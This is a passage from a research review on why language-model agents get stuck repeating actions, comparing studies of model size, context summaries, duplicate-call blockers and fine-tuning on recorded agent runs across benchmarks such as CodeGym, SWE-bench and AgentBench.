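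When the branches were four steps long, even a model with 85 million parameters failed to learn the right turn. Under greedy decoding, it went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. With branches of two steps, the same kind of model learned the turn and did not loop.

They then trained models of three sizes on the short branches, using the same data and settings:

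| Parameters | Layers | Average returns from junction to start, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 1 | 52.96 |
| 14.2 million | 2 | 10.35 |
| 85 million | 12 | 0 |

Here, greater size removed the looping without any change in training. (The figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Pipis and colleagues retrained the models after fixing an error in their setup.)

Raising the temperature stopped most of the looping on the longer branches, but the model still had not learned the right turn. In a version of the task where the walker sometimes explored wrong branches, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

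### Evidence for training in the same study

Two other results from Pipis and colleagues are hard to explain by ability alone. In another version of the maze, the walker chose a branch at random, went to its end and started over if it was the wrong one. A model with 85 million parameters tended to choose the same branches repeatedly under greedy decoding, and it reached the goal only 44.43% of the time. Pipis and colleagues then changed the training examples so that the walker slightly favored branches it had not yet tried. A model of the same size trained on these examples never repeated a branch under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. The examples showed what to do after a failed attempt, which is the remedy proposed under the third view.

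Pipis and colleagues also tested real models. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a Qwen model tuned for mathematics, both trained to follow instructions, rarely looped, even under a looser test for looping. Their reasoning counterparts looped often, although developers build such models to solve harder problems. Pipis and colleagues suggest that reasoning data contains more backtracking and restating, which gives a struggling model the easy action to fall back on. Further light reinforcement learning made little difference to Phi-4's reasoning model, which looped in 43% of responses before it and 45% after.

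All of this concerns repeated text within a single answer. The argument about hard and easy steps carries over to agents, because a tool call is also one of several short pieces of text the model could write next. But unlike a model writing a single answer, an agent receives new information from outside after each action, and an informative observation can turn a hard step into an easy one. The argument also applies only if the easy action is common in the training data. Listing files or writing a plan probably is, but sending the same broken command five times probably isn't. Also, not every agent loop involves a hard step, since gpt-3.5-turbo only had to walk to cabinet 2 in the soap task.

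### Repeated actions in larger models

*TIDE* (2026) counts an action as part of a loop if it belongs to a cycle that returns the environment to an earlier state and exactly repeats the cycle just before it. The table shows the percentage of actions in such loops for a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

| Models, by billions of parameters | Stacking blocks | Frozen lake | Sudoku | Household | Web shopping |
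|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 → 30 | 15.8 → 1.0 | 32.0 → 37.7 | 22.5 → 4.2 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 36.7 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3 reasoning models, 4 → 30 | 28.5 → 2.0 | 9.8 → 5.3 | 34.3 → 2.2 | 4.4 → 1.3 | 4.5 → 0.7 |
| Llama 3, 8 → 70 | 3.2 → 0.0 | 5.4 → 9.5 | 14.7 → 2.7 | 0.9 → 0.0 | 2.1 → 1.6 |
| GLM-4, 9 → 32 | 7.6 → 1.2 | 16.7 → 5.1 | 9.5 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.1 |

The larger model looped less in 17 of the 20 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions were in Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid of ice with holes in it.

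Across families, the link between ability and looping is much weaker. The smaller Qwen3 model without long reasoning solved 59% of the Frozen Lake games, and 32% of its actions were in loops. The smaller Llama solved only 12%, but just 5.4% of its actions were in loops. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved nearly all of the block, ice and Sudoku puzzles, yet more than 9% of its actions in the household and shopping tasks were in loops. Models within a family also differ in more than size. The two Llama models come from different releases, and by the time these models came out, developers had begun to train chat models to use tools.

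If looping depends on how hard a task is for a given model, stronger models should still loop on harder tasks. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) tests this with a game in which models follow links from one Wikipedia article to another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the easy games and recovered in 62% of those cases. On medium games, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 recovered from 29% of its loops and Llama from 17%. On hard games, Kimi K2 visited its most-visited page 6.2 times on average. Chen and colleagues found that even the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes looped under context compression, and that it failed 48% of those runs, compared with 12% of its other runs.

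### Scale without agent training

The third and fourth views imply different results for models that vary in size but have had no agent training. If general ability is the main factor, the larger models should loop less in the same scaffold. If the lack of agent training is the main factor, they should keep looping until developers train them on agent runs, and that training should reduce looping in small models too.

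Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, ran a similar test on plain text with Pythia, a family of eight models trained the same way on the same data. The models had to complete lists with more entries than there were real answers, such as 25 colors in the Olympic rings. Small models repeated earlier items, while larger ones repeated less and gave more correct items but also made up more false ones. When the lists were about invented people, false items rose from about 15% of answers in models below one billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and repetition fell.

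So scale alone did reduce repetition, but when the larger models had no right answer, they made one up. Training models to follow instructions generally had the same effect, which suggests that chat tuning does not itself cause repetition. An agent that stops repeating a failed command may similarly start inventing file names or results, which would look like an improvement if only loops were counted.

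Completing a list is still quite different from acting on observations, and Gumaan tested tool calls only in small models. Pan and colleagues came closer to the test that would separate the two views. They measured loop rates in programming agents at several model sizes, before and after training on agent runs.

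## Does a better record of past actions stop the repetition?

If agents loop because their prompts leave out what they have already done, restoring that record should end the loops. If they loop because they copy whatever is in the prompt, restoring the record could make the loops worse. If the model can't come up with a better action, or never learned to use a record of its own actions, the record should make little difference. Researchers can test these explanations without training a model, by editing the prompt and looking at what the agent does next.

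Chen and colleagues ran the most thorough tests. They also propose a training method, but the results in this section come from models that had not been trained with it. Their main agent was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and their main test set was CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves with a series of tool calls. The agent had up to 30 rounds per task.

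### Deleting the record of one call

Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before the agent's next action, and made two versions of each, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without them. Qwen3-8B repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the history included it and in 48.8% when it didn't. An agent that loses the record of a finished step will therefore often repeat the step, as the memory explanation predicts.

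They then went to 150 points at which an agent had looped and rebuilt the prompt in six ways:

| What the prompt contained | Next action repeated the call |
|---|---|
| History up to just before the call was first made | 73.7% |
| The same, plus a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% |
| The same, with the note also giving the result | 29.0% |
| History up to just after the call | 4.9% |
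| Full history up to the loop | 16.5% |
| Full history with the record of the call deleted | 53.3% |

Mentioning the call without its result did not change how often the model repeated it. If the text of a call were enough to make this model copy it, the repetition rate should have risen, although the note was not written as an action and so gave the model less to copy. Adding the result greatly reduced repetition, so the model seems to skip a call mainly when it already has the answer. This effect weakened as later steps accumulated, with the repetition rate rising from 4.9% right after the call to 16.5% by the time of the loop.

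The wording of the record hardly mattered. At another 150 looping points, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with neither. This suggests that the scaffold could easily reduce repetition by keeping a short log of past actions when the history gets too long.

### Full histories, summaries and logs

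A better record of past actions did not stop the repetition in whole runs. Chen and colleagues had the scaffold compress the context whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens. The scaffold kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and prompted the model to summarize the rest while keeping exact values, results and executed actions. Other versions added an explicit log to the summary or managed the history differently.

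| What the scaffold kept | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Standard summary | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summary with a trace of every executed call | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary with a warning about past actions | 54.0% | 24.0% |
| Summary with a ledger of tried actions | 62.7% | 23.3% |
| Retrieval of older steps from a memory | 42.7% | 27.7% |
| Recent history only | 65.3% | 18.0% |

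Each log's loop rate comes from one run through 300 tasks, so it has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, and the differences between the logs and the standard summary may be due to chance. No log brought the loop rate close to the rate with the full history, and even with the full history the agent looped in 29.0% of runs.

Chen and colleagues also checked which calls the compressed agent repeated. In 25.2% of runs, it repeated a call that still appeared word for word in the prompt. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the scaffold had already summarized. Lost detail can therefore explain somewhat more than half of the looping runs under compression, but not the rest, which are about as common as looping runs when the agent has the full history.

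A loop rate of 29.0% may seem hard to square with a 3.3% chance of repeating the latest call, but small chances add up over a run. With the full history, runs averaged about 12 steps. If each step had a 3.3% chance of being a repeat, 1 − 0.967¹², or about 33%, of runs would contain one. The real chance is not constant. With the full history, 2.3% of the first five steps were looping actions, and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20 were. (Part of that rise comes from selection, because only the harder tasks last that long.)

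Greedy decoding did not explain the looping either. Raising the temperature to 0.7 under compression gave a loop rate of 63.3%, and penalizing tokens that had already appeared gave 65.7%. Agents solved slightly more tasks with either setting than with greedy decoding, so more frequent looping does not always mean fewer tasks solved.

### Can the model recognize a repeat?

Perhaps Qwen3-8B can't find an old entry in a long prompt. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested this by giving the model 400 records, one at a time, each with a four-character code. Serval instructed the model to report a duplicate if the code had appeared before, and kept all earlier records in the prompt.

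The model missed 11 of 220 duplicates when the earlier copy was 5 or 40 records back. Late in the run, it missed 20 of 80 when the copy was 150 records back and 8 of 80 when it was 300 back. It also reported new codes as duplicates, once in the first 200 steps and 39 times in the next 200. Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters made far fewer errors.

An average CodeGym run is much shorter than 40 steps, so the distance back to earlier actions is a poor explanation for the loops there. The model could probably have identified most of its repeats if prompted to check for them. In an agent run, it has to check unprompted while also working on the task, and a log of past actions doesn't make it check.

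A log can also cause new errors. When Serval listed the codes seen so far before each new record, errors in recognizing duplicates fell to about a quarter in the main comparison. The model also had to number the records as it went. It did this perfectly without the list, but with the list it lost count in all 20 runs. Irrelevant text had the same effect on the count, so the problem was not specific to logs.

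### Gemini and other models

Three of Google's Gemini models also looped more under compression. Their runs were short, so Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to 1,400 tokens. Compression still occurred only in longer runs, and longer runs contain more loops anyway. The fairest comparison therefore uses the same tasks in both settings:

| Model | Tasks compared | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summary |
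|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 191 | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 226 | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 139 | 33.1% | 61.9% |

These are the tasks on which compression occurred. Looping makes a run longer and therefore more likely to be compressed, which could inflate the figures in the last column, but choosing tasks by the length of their full-history runs gave similar ratios. An explicit log did not help here either, as 64.4% of compressed runs looped when the scaffold gave Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite a structured trace of its past actions.

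Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. Its loop rate was 44.0% with the full history and 43.7% with summaries, so missing records apparently contributed little to its loops.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of summaries more directly in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, using another model, MiniMax-M3, in a set of simulated phone and web apps called AppWorld. At 590 points where the scaffold compressed the history, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions from either the raw recent history or the summary. The first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail or be blocked after a summary than after the raw history. Repeats of earlier calls rose by 3 points at that step and by more at the next. The agent seems to have tried something that no longer worked, then gone back to look up the information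 it had lost.

Summaries also made the agent worse at stopping. Under the tightest limit, Min and colleagues sampled what the agent would do when it should have ended the run. It ended the run in 66.6% of samples with the full history but only 44.6% with the summary. When the scaffold dropped the oldest messages instead, the figure was 77.2%. A poor record can therefore produce the third pattern from 2023, in which the agent finishes the job and keeps going. But even with the full history, the agent failed to stop in a third of samples.

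### Refusing repeated calls

A scaffold can also stop repeated actions by blocking them. Chen and colleagues tried a duplicate blocker that returned the earlier result with a warning whenever the agent proposed a call it had already made. This puts the missing record back in the prompt when the agent tries to repeat a call.

The agent still proposed repeats in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker, compared with 69.8% without it. Very few looping actions still ran, but the agent used almost as many steps (14.71 per task, compared with 15.00) and solved almost the same share of tasks (25.3%, compared with 25.1%). The blocker also blocks useful repeats. In runs without it, about 30% of repeated calls returned something new.

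Other scaffolds also filter calls that are merely similar. *Reducing Redundant Actions in ReAct Agents via Semantic Filtering* (ICML 2026) tested this on HotpotQA. The scaffold turned each search into an embedding, skipped it if it was too close in meaning to an earlier one, and told the model so. On a sample of questions, this raised F1, a measure of how well the words of the answer match the correct one, by up to 10% for Qwen2.5 models. The agents made 5 to 6% fewer calls to the model. With Llama models, the filter made the answers worse.

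One reason may be that similar searches are often useful. In CodeGym runs with the full history, Chen and colleagues found near-duplicate calls in about three quarters of tasks, and these calls were more common in tasks the agent solved. When one search term returns nothing, an agent may try a slightly different one, as a person would.

*Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) compares a semantic filter with a check for exact repeats. With the semantic filter, tool calls fell from 1.56 to 1.40 per question and F1 stayed at about 0.24. The paper suggests that many of the removed calls were low-value repetitions. But the number of calls it classed as redundant barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.43 per question, so most of the removed calls must have been ones it did not class as redundant.

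Another option is to end the run when the model repeats an action. *Focused ReAct* (2024) does this by prompting the model to give a final answer from the information it has. It also restates the question during the run. Together, these changes raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 14.0% to 23.3%, so the gain may be due as much to restating the question as to stopping early. Stopping early also suits quiz questions better than repair tasks, which it can leave half-finished.

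### Do loops make runs fail?

Runs that loop fail more often. Under compression, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others, while Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 41% and 13%. Across the six Qwen and Gemini models that Chen and colleagues compared, looping runs failed 59.5% of the time on average and loop-free runs 33.4%.

This does not prove that loops cause failure, because a hard task can cause both. An agent that can't find the answer keeps trying, and a longer run has more chances to contain a repeat. In Chen and colleagues' results with the full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in tasks with an exact loop and 2.00 times as high in tasks where the agent repeated a call and got new information. The repeats that returned new information were not loops, so the link between loops and failure probably comes largely from the difficulty of the task.

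In a rough experimental check, the blocker stopped nearly all looping actions from running, but the agent solved no more tasks. Running a call twice evidently didn't make the agent fail. The wasted turns may still have done harm, because the agent spent a turn on every call that the scaffold refused.

### Why a record helps in one study and hurts in another

Two studies disagree, though less than it seems, about how the record of a call affects repetition. Chen and colleagues found that it made a repeat much less likely, while Gumaan found that it made one more likely (a negative corrective gain).

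Gumaan mostly measured deliberately broken calls that the models would rarely write, so the record could raise their probability many times over and still leave it small. Chen and colleagues measured calls the agent had chosen itself, which were already likely, so the record could lower their probability much more than it could raise it. When Gumaan let a small model make its own mistakes, deleting the failed step increased repetition, as it did for Qwen3-8B.

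Chen and colleagues also studied completed calls, while Gumaan studied failed ones. A completed call gives the agent a result and a reason to move on, but after an error the agent still needs whatever it was trying to get. This may explain part of the difference in results, but not all of it. When Gumaan showed the models the same broken call followed by an invented report of success, the log-probability of writing the call again still rose by about 16.6 nats on average, nearly as much as the 17.4 nats after an error. Having the text of the call in context made these small models more likely to repeat it, whether the observation reported success or an error.

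Model size may therefore matter more. The effect shrank with size in Gumaan's tests, and it was nearly absent in most of the larger models that Woo and colleagues tested. But larger models still looped over whole runs. With the full history, the loop rate was 29.0% for Qwen3-8B, 33.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 26.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version. A larger model may be less likely to copy its last call but still repeat one from ten steps earlier.

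Some researchers recommend clearing failed attempts from the prompt. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) argues for this mathematically, treating a task as a series of *T* tool calls that must all succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ in a clean prompt and with a higher probability ε₁ once the prompt contains a failed attempt. The chance of completing the task then drops from (1 − ε₀)ᵀ to (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. Gumaan reports that a fit to results on a set of programming tasks put ε₁ at 7.1 times ε₀. With ten calls and an ε₀ of 1%, success would drop from 90% to 48%. However, tasks that need a second attempt are harder on average, which could account for some of the higher failure rate even if the record did no harm.

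An experiment to settle the matter would have to vary model size, call outcome and run length together. Researchers could take models of different sizes from one family, let each act freely, and stop some runs after a failed call and others after a successful one. They would restore the environment to that state and continue many times from three prompts: one with the exact record, one with a paraphrase of the call and its result, and one with no record. They would count immediate repeats, then let the runs finish and count loops and solved tasks. If copying drives the repetition, the exact record should do worse than the paraphrase. If missing information drives it, the exact record and the paraphrase should do equally well, and both should do better than no record. Chen and colleagues found this second pattern at single steps, for completed calls in Qwen3-8B.

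Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, restarted agents from 197 points in 82 runs, nine times with the raw history and nine times with a summary of it. At 151 of the points, the summary made the rest of the run longer on average, but only 12 summaries added more than five steps. One continuation of each kind per point would have missed much of this, because the same agent can take quite different paths from the same prompt.

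### What this implies for 2023

None of these experiments used the models behind AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Qwen3 and the Gemini 3 models came out in 2025 and 2026, after developers had begun to train chat models to use tools. That training may have taught them to skip a call whose result is already in the prompt. If so, GPT-3.5 would have gained less from a better record than Qwen3-8B did. GPT-3.5 had the whole record in its prompt when it kept opening and closing cabinet 1.

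The scaffolds also differed. AutoGPT's prompt was about as short as the compressed prompts in CodeGym, but it retrieved old steps by similarity of meaning and did not ask the model to summarize them in the same way. The closest match to AutoGPT is the retrieval memory, which had a loop rate of 42.7%. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, is the oldest model Chen and colleagues tested and the only one for which compression made no difference. This is weak evidence, from a single model, that missing records mattered less for earlier models. The open Llama 2 chat models from 2023 are still available, so researchers could run the record-deletion test on them.

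## Does fine-tuning on recorded agent runs stop it?

Researchers began training the Llama 2 chat models on agent runs in 2023, the year AutoGPT came out. Such training is the obvious remedy if the third view is right and chat-tuned models loop because they were never trained on agent runs.

The usual method starts with a stronger model, which works through many tasks as an agent while the scaffold records each trajectory. The researchers check the results automatically, for example by running a program's tests, and discard the runs that failed. They then fine-tune the weaker model to predict what the stronger one did. At step *t* of a recorded run, the weaker model receives the record so far, *c*ₜ, and training raises the probability of the action that came next, *a*ₜ, by reducing

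loss = −Σₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

The sum covers only the stronger model's thoughts and actions, so the weaker model reads the observations but does not learn to predict them. If GPT-4 finds cabinet 1 empty and writes "go to cabinet 2", training makes the weaker model more likely to write that command after an empty cabinet. In the soap task, gpt-3.5-turbo never wrote that command.

The recorded runs are off-policy, meaning that a stronger model produced them, so the mistakes in the prompts are that model's. Filtering out failed runs also removes those that got stuck for good. The weaker model therefore gets little training on prompts full of its own failures, even though compounding errors can still lead it to such prompts.

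### Llama 2 before and after training

In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected runs in six of the eight AgentBench environments, mostly with GPT-4 as the agent. They kept 1,866 runs from 35,341 tasks. A run had to be fully correct, except in web browsing, where a score of two thirds was enough. They also treated three identical outputs in a row as a failure, so the data should contain no loops of that kind. Training on unfiltered runs instead lowered the smallest model's combined score on the six environments from 1.96 to 1.34.

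They fine-tuned all three sizes of Llama 2 chat on a mix of 20% agent runs and 80% ordinary conversations. The combined scores in the table are scaled so that the average model in the comparison gets 1.

| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks solved | 2% → 84% | 2% → 76% | 6% → 86% |
| Web shopping score | 4.4 → 63.6 | 7.2 → 70.8 | 1.5 → 64.9 |
| Knowledge graph score | 0.0 → 18.1 | 0.0 → 26.8 | 0.0 → 47.0 |
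| Six new agent tasks, combined | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.49 → 0.78 | 0.51 → 1.40 |
| Same tasks, after training on conversations only | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| General tests, combined | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.95 → 0.96 |

In the household game, even the smallest trained model did better than GPT-4, which solved 78% of the tasks. Six of the 50 test tasks closely resembled training text, far too few to explain the gain. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and conversation barely changed, which suggests that low general ability was not the main reason Llama 2 had failed at the household tasks before training.

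Zeng and colleagues also used fixed rules to sort the errors in failed runs from the household, shopping and knowledge graph tasks. Llama 2 often repeated itself or chose invalid actions, and the trained models did so noticeably less. The trained models failed 14 to 24% of tasks in the household game, so repetition caused failure in at most that share of tasks.

Two pairs of runs show the effect of fine-tuning. In a household task, the 70-billion-parameter model repeated one action until it failed the task, while the fine-tuned version tried something else after a failure. In a knowledge graph task, the model without fine-tuning got an error from a function call and told the user to implement the function instead of fixing the call. A model might do this if its earlier training had always left the work to a user. Zeng and colleagues speculate that Llama 2 already had the abilities an agent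 needs and performed poorly because it hadn't been trained on agent data.

The results on new tasks are less favorable to this conjecture. For the two smaller models, training on conversations alone did about as well as the full mixture. Training on agent runs alone cut the smallest model's score from 0.38 to 0.09. In environments outside the training data, only the largest model clearly benefited from training on agent runs. Much of what the smaller models learned was probably specific to the six training environments, such as the need to walk to a cabinet before looking inside. Learning that would prevent the soap loop but would not teach the model how to get out of a loop elsewhere.

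*AgentRefine* (2025) reports that models trained with earlier agent-tuning methods are "frequently stuck in the same mistake for a long while", and attributes this to overfitting to a few hand-built environments. According to the paper, the models memorize which action follows which observation and cannot adapt when an action turns out to be wrong.

### Loop rates in programming agents

Pan and colleagues measured loops directly, before and after training three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a chat-tuned model for programming. They tested the models on SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real bug report and the project's code, then checks whether the agent's changes fix the bug. They used two subsets, Lite (300 simpler tasks) and Verified (500 tasks that people had checked).

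The 491 training runs came from other Python projects. GPT-4o produced 424 of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67, although GPT-4o solved fewer than one in ten of the tasks it tried. Tests before and after training both used the OpenHands scaffold and greedy decoding, and the loop rates are measured by the three-in-a-row rule.

| Test set and model size | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
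| Lite, 7 billion | 47.0% → 31.0% | 1.0% → 10.0% | 20.3 → 22.2 |
| Lite, 14 billion | 31.7% → 27.1% | 2.7% → 12.7% | 23.2 → 21.4 |
| Lite, 32 billion | 16.7% → 18.1% | 3.0% → 15.3% | 15.5 → 29.3 |
| Verified, 7 billion | 39.6% → 21.0% | 1.8% → 10.6% | 21.9 → 35.3 |
| Verified, 14 billion | 32.1% → 21.3% | 4.0% → 16.4% | 25.5 → 30.1 |
| Verified, 32 billion | 29.4% → 23.8% | 7.0% → 20.6% | 24.6 → 31.6 |

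The loop rate fell in five of the six comparisons. The smallest model's drops on Lite and Verified, and the middle model's drop on Verified, are too large to be chance. On Lite, the middle model's 4.6-point drop and the largest model's 1.5-point rise are within the margin of error, and the largest model's drop on Verified is at the edge of it.

Pan and colleagues attribute the rise to the largest model's already low loop rate on Lite. That model's runs on Lite also nearly doubled in length after training, which may have contributed. Before training, it made no code changes in 27.0% of its Lite runs, so some of those runs may have ended before a loop could start.

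Before training, larger models looped less, as the fourth view predicts. After training, this was still true on Lite, but on Verified all three sizes looped in 21 to 24% of runs. The smallest model after training looped less on Verified than the largest model before training, 21.0% against 29.4%, which favors the third view. On Lite, however, the small trained model looped more than the large untrained one, 31.0% against 16.7%.

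After training, the models solved between 3 and 10 times as many tasks, but the loop rate never fell by as much as half. The drop in looping also didn't match the gain in success from model to model. On Lite, the largest model solved five times as many tasks with no drop in looping. On Verified, the smallest model's loop rate fell by 18.6 percentage points but its success rate rose by only 8.8. Many of the runs that no longer looped must therefore have failed in some other way. Training evidently also helped in ways other than reducing loops. For example, the mid-sized model left the code untouched in 44.9% of its Verified runs before training and 14.5% after.

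The scaffold, the tasks, the decoding and the model's size stayed the same, so none of them can explain the drop in loops. The experiment doesn't show which part of the training mattered, because GPT-4o's runs contain examples both of continuing after an observation and of finding and fixing Python bugs. A model that has learned more about fixing bugs is less likely to run out of ideas, which is the cause of loops according to the fourth view. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a second copy of the model on the same bug fixes as finished patches, without the steps that led to them. If that copy looped just as little, the drop would not depend on learning from agent runs.

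### A failed attempt at self-training

Pan and colleagues also tried adding the model's own successes to the training data. The trained 32-billion-parameter model attempted each training task six times at a temperature of 0.5, and 868 attempts succeeded. They then fine-tuned the original model on these 868 runs and the 491 earlier ones. The resulting model solved 8.7% of tasks on Lite, down from 15.3% with the earlier runs alone. They give no loop rate for this model.

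The researchers suspect that a stronger starting model or a more advanced training method would have done better. Easy tasks may also have contributed to the problem, because a model that attempts every task several times gets most of its successes on the easy ones. In a different scaffold, which led the model through fixed stages, the researchers limited how many successes each task could add to the training data. Two rounds of self-training with this scaffold raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 7.0% to 10.0% on Lite, and the 32-billion-parameter model from 19.0% to 19.7%.

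### Ten times as many runs

More data from a better teacher might have removed the remaining loops. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,016 successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To get enough tasks, they inserted bugs into 128 Python projects. The trained model solved 40.2% of Verified, up from 6.8% before training and about twice the rate of Pan and colleagues' model.

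The fine-tuned model still repeated itself far more than its teacher, Claude. Over 25% of its runs contained the same command at least ten times in a row, compared with under 4% of Claude's. Pipis and colleagues found a similar gap between student and teacher models in mathematics.

This count ignores a command's arguments, so an agent that opens ten different files in a row counts as repetitive. Commands for viewing files made up 73% of the longest sequences, and in many of them the agent was paging through a file when a search would have been quicker. Some of these sequences would not be loops under Pan and colleagues' rule, so the two percentages can't be compared. Yang and colleagues don't give the count for the model before training, so we can't tell how much repetition the training removed.

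Part of the gap between student and teacher may come from the scaffold, which gave the trained model only the five most recent tool outputs at each step. Chen and colleagues' record-deletion tests suggest that missing tool outputs cause a good deal of repetition.

Runs with a ten-command repetition failed 89% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the scaffold to interrupt repetition. The new scaffold warned the model after four views in a row, or after six uses of any other command. If the model continued, the scaffold resampled each action up to ten times until one used a different command, and it raised the temperature if the repetition went on. Repetition fell sharply, but the share of solved tasks also fell slightly, from 40.2% to 38.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that repetition may be a symptom of the model's difficulty with a task rather than a cause of failure. Chen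 and colleagues' duplicate blocker had much the same result.

The training also carried over poorly to other programming languages. On 300 tasks in nine languages other than Python, the model solved 8.4%, compared with 6.5% before training and 43% for Claude. Yang and colleagues noticed that the trained model sometimes wrote Python-like code in files that were clearly in another language.

### Tests from 2026

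Chen and colleagues included two versions of this training in their comparisons. Both used Qwen3-8B on the CodeGym tasks, with the scaffold compressing the history. The loop rates follow their same-call, same-observation rule.

| Training | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Imitating runs that solved their tasks | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.61 |
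| Imitating runs recorded with the full history | 43.7% | 26.3% | 11.52 |

Both versions cut the number of looping runs by about a quarter, which is within the range that Pan and colleagues found. Both left the loop rate above the 29.0% that the untrained model reached when given the full history. The model that imitated solved runs also solved fewer tasks than before. Its runs were almost a third shorter, so it may have learned to finish sooner without getting better at solving the tasks.

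A much stronger student trained on a much stronger teacher's runs still repeated calls, though less often. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) built a customer-support agent by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on 8,178 runs by GPT-5.5, after removing runs that never reached an outcome and runs whose answers contained unsupported claims. In about 5 to 7% of cases, the trained model called a tool, got an empty result, and kept making the same call, even after receiving a message from the scaffold that it had already made that call.

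This is close to what Finance-GPT did with the Forbes article, except that the repeated message here was explicit. Stoianov and colleagues attribute this behavior to the filtered data, since a model does not learn to recover from errors that have been removed from its training runs. So they inserted artificial loops into some of the recorded runs, each followed by a way out, and trained the model only on the way out.

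## Does training on the agent's own attempts do more?

If agents loop because they lack experience of their own mistakes, training that includes their own runs should reduce looping more than a teacher's clean demonstrations do. A strong teacher seldom gets stuck where a weaker student would, so its successful runs rarely show how to escape a loop. The student's own runs contain real loops, which could replace the artificial ones that Stoianov and colleagues had to insert. Training an agent to imitate its own successes is evidently not enough, since Pan and colleagues' model got worse when they tried it. Later methods use the agent's own attempts in other ways.

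### A teacher that takes over at a random turn

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, mixed the two kinds of data within a single run. The model being trained (the student) starts working on a software bug, and at a random point in the first 30 turns a stronger model (the expert) takes over and finishes the task. The expert receives the full record but no hint that another model produced it. The student then trains only on the expert's actions. Its own mistakes stay in the prompt, so it learns how an expert would respond to them without learning to repeat them. In one example, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, fixed it and tested the fix.

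The idea comes from DAgger, an older algorithm in which the learner takes every action and the expert only supplies what it would have done at each step. Lauffer and colleagues instead let the expert finish the run, so that the project's tests could check the result, and kept only the runs that passed.

They also measured how far students drift from the expert. They ran ten tasks 50 times with each model, embedded the record at every turn, and compared the students' embeddings with the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and then grew more slowly. The students drifted even though they had already been trained to imitate thousands of the expert's runs.

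The corrections improved success. A student with 32 billion parameters initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. After further training on 961 corrected runs and 961 complete expert runs, it solved 39.0%, or 23 more tasks than after training on 2,000 complete expert runs. Some of that gap could be chance, because the benchmark has 500 tasks and each kind of training was done only once. When training also covered the student's own actions, the score was only 31.8%. Training only on the student's successful runs made it much worse.

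Looping did not improve in the same way. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and name one cause of the failure. Their percentages, multiplied together, imply that about 12% of the original student's failed runs got stuck in a loop and never submitted a repair, compared with 9% after training on 3,000 complete expert runs and 10% after training on the best mixture of corrections and expert runs. The corrections therefore seem to have taught the student more about fixing bugs than about leaving loops.

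The filter may be part of the reason. Lauffer and colleagues removed any run with the same action three times in a row, or with a file-reading command 20 or more times in a row. These runs had passed the tests, because some tasks are easy enough to solve despite a loop. But long series of nearly identical actions have an outsized effect on training, since each repeat is another example to imitate. For a student with 7 billion parameters, the filter removed only 8.5% of the runs. That student solved 13.3% of SWE-bench Lite before the training, 17% after training with the filter, and 11% after training without it. The larger student solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Verified with the filter and 36.4% without it.

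But the same rule would also remove a run in which the student gets stuck in a loop and the expert then breaks out of it, which is the kind of example a student that loops needs to train on.

### A teacher that steps in when the agent loops

In *MobileWeave*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the teacher help when the agent got stuck in a loop. Their agents operate phone apps from screenshots. The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,332 successful runs by a larger model, after discarding any run that stalled by repeating an action on an unchanged screen. The trained model often looped. The researchers attribute this to the discarded runs, since the remaining examples showed how to complete a task but not how to resume after a stall.

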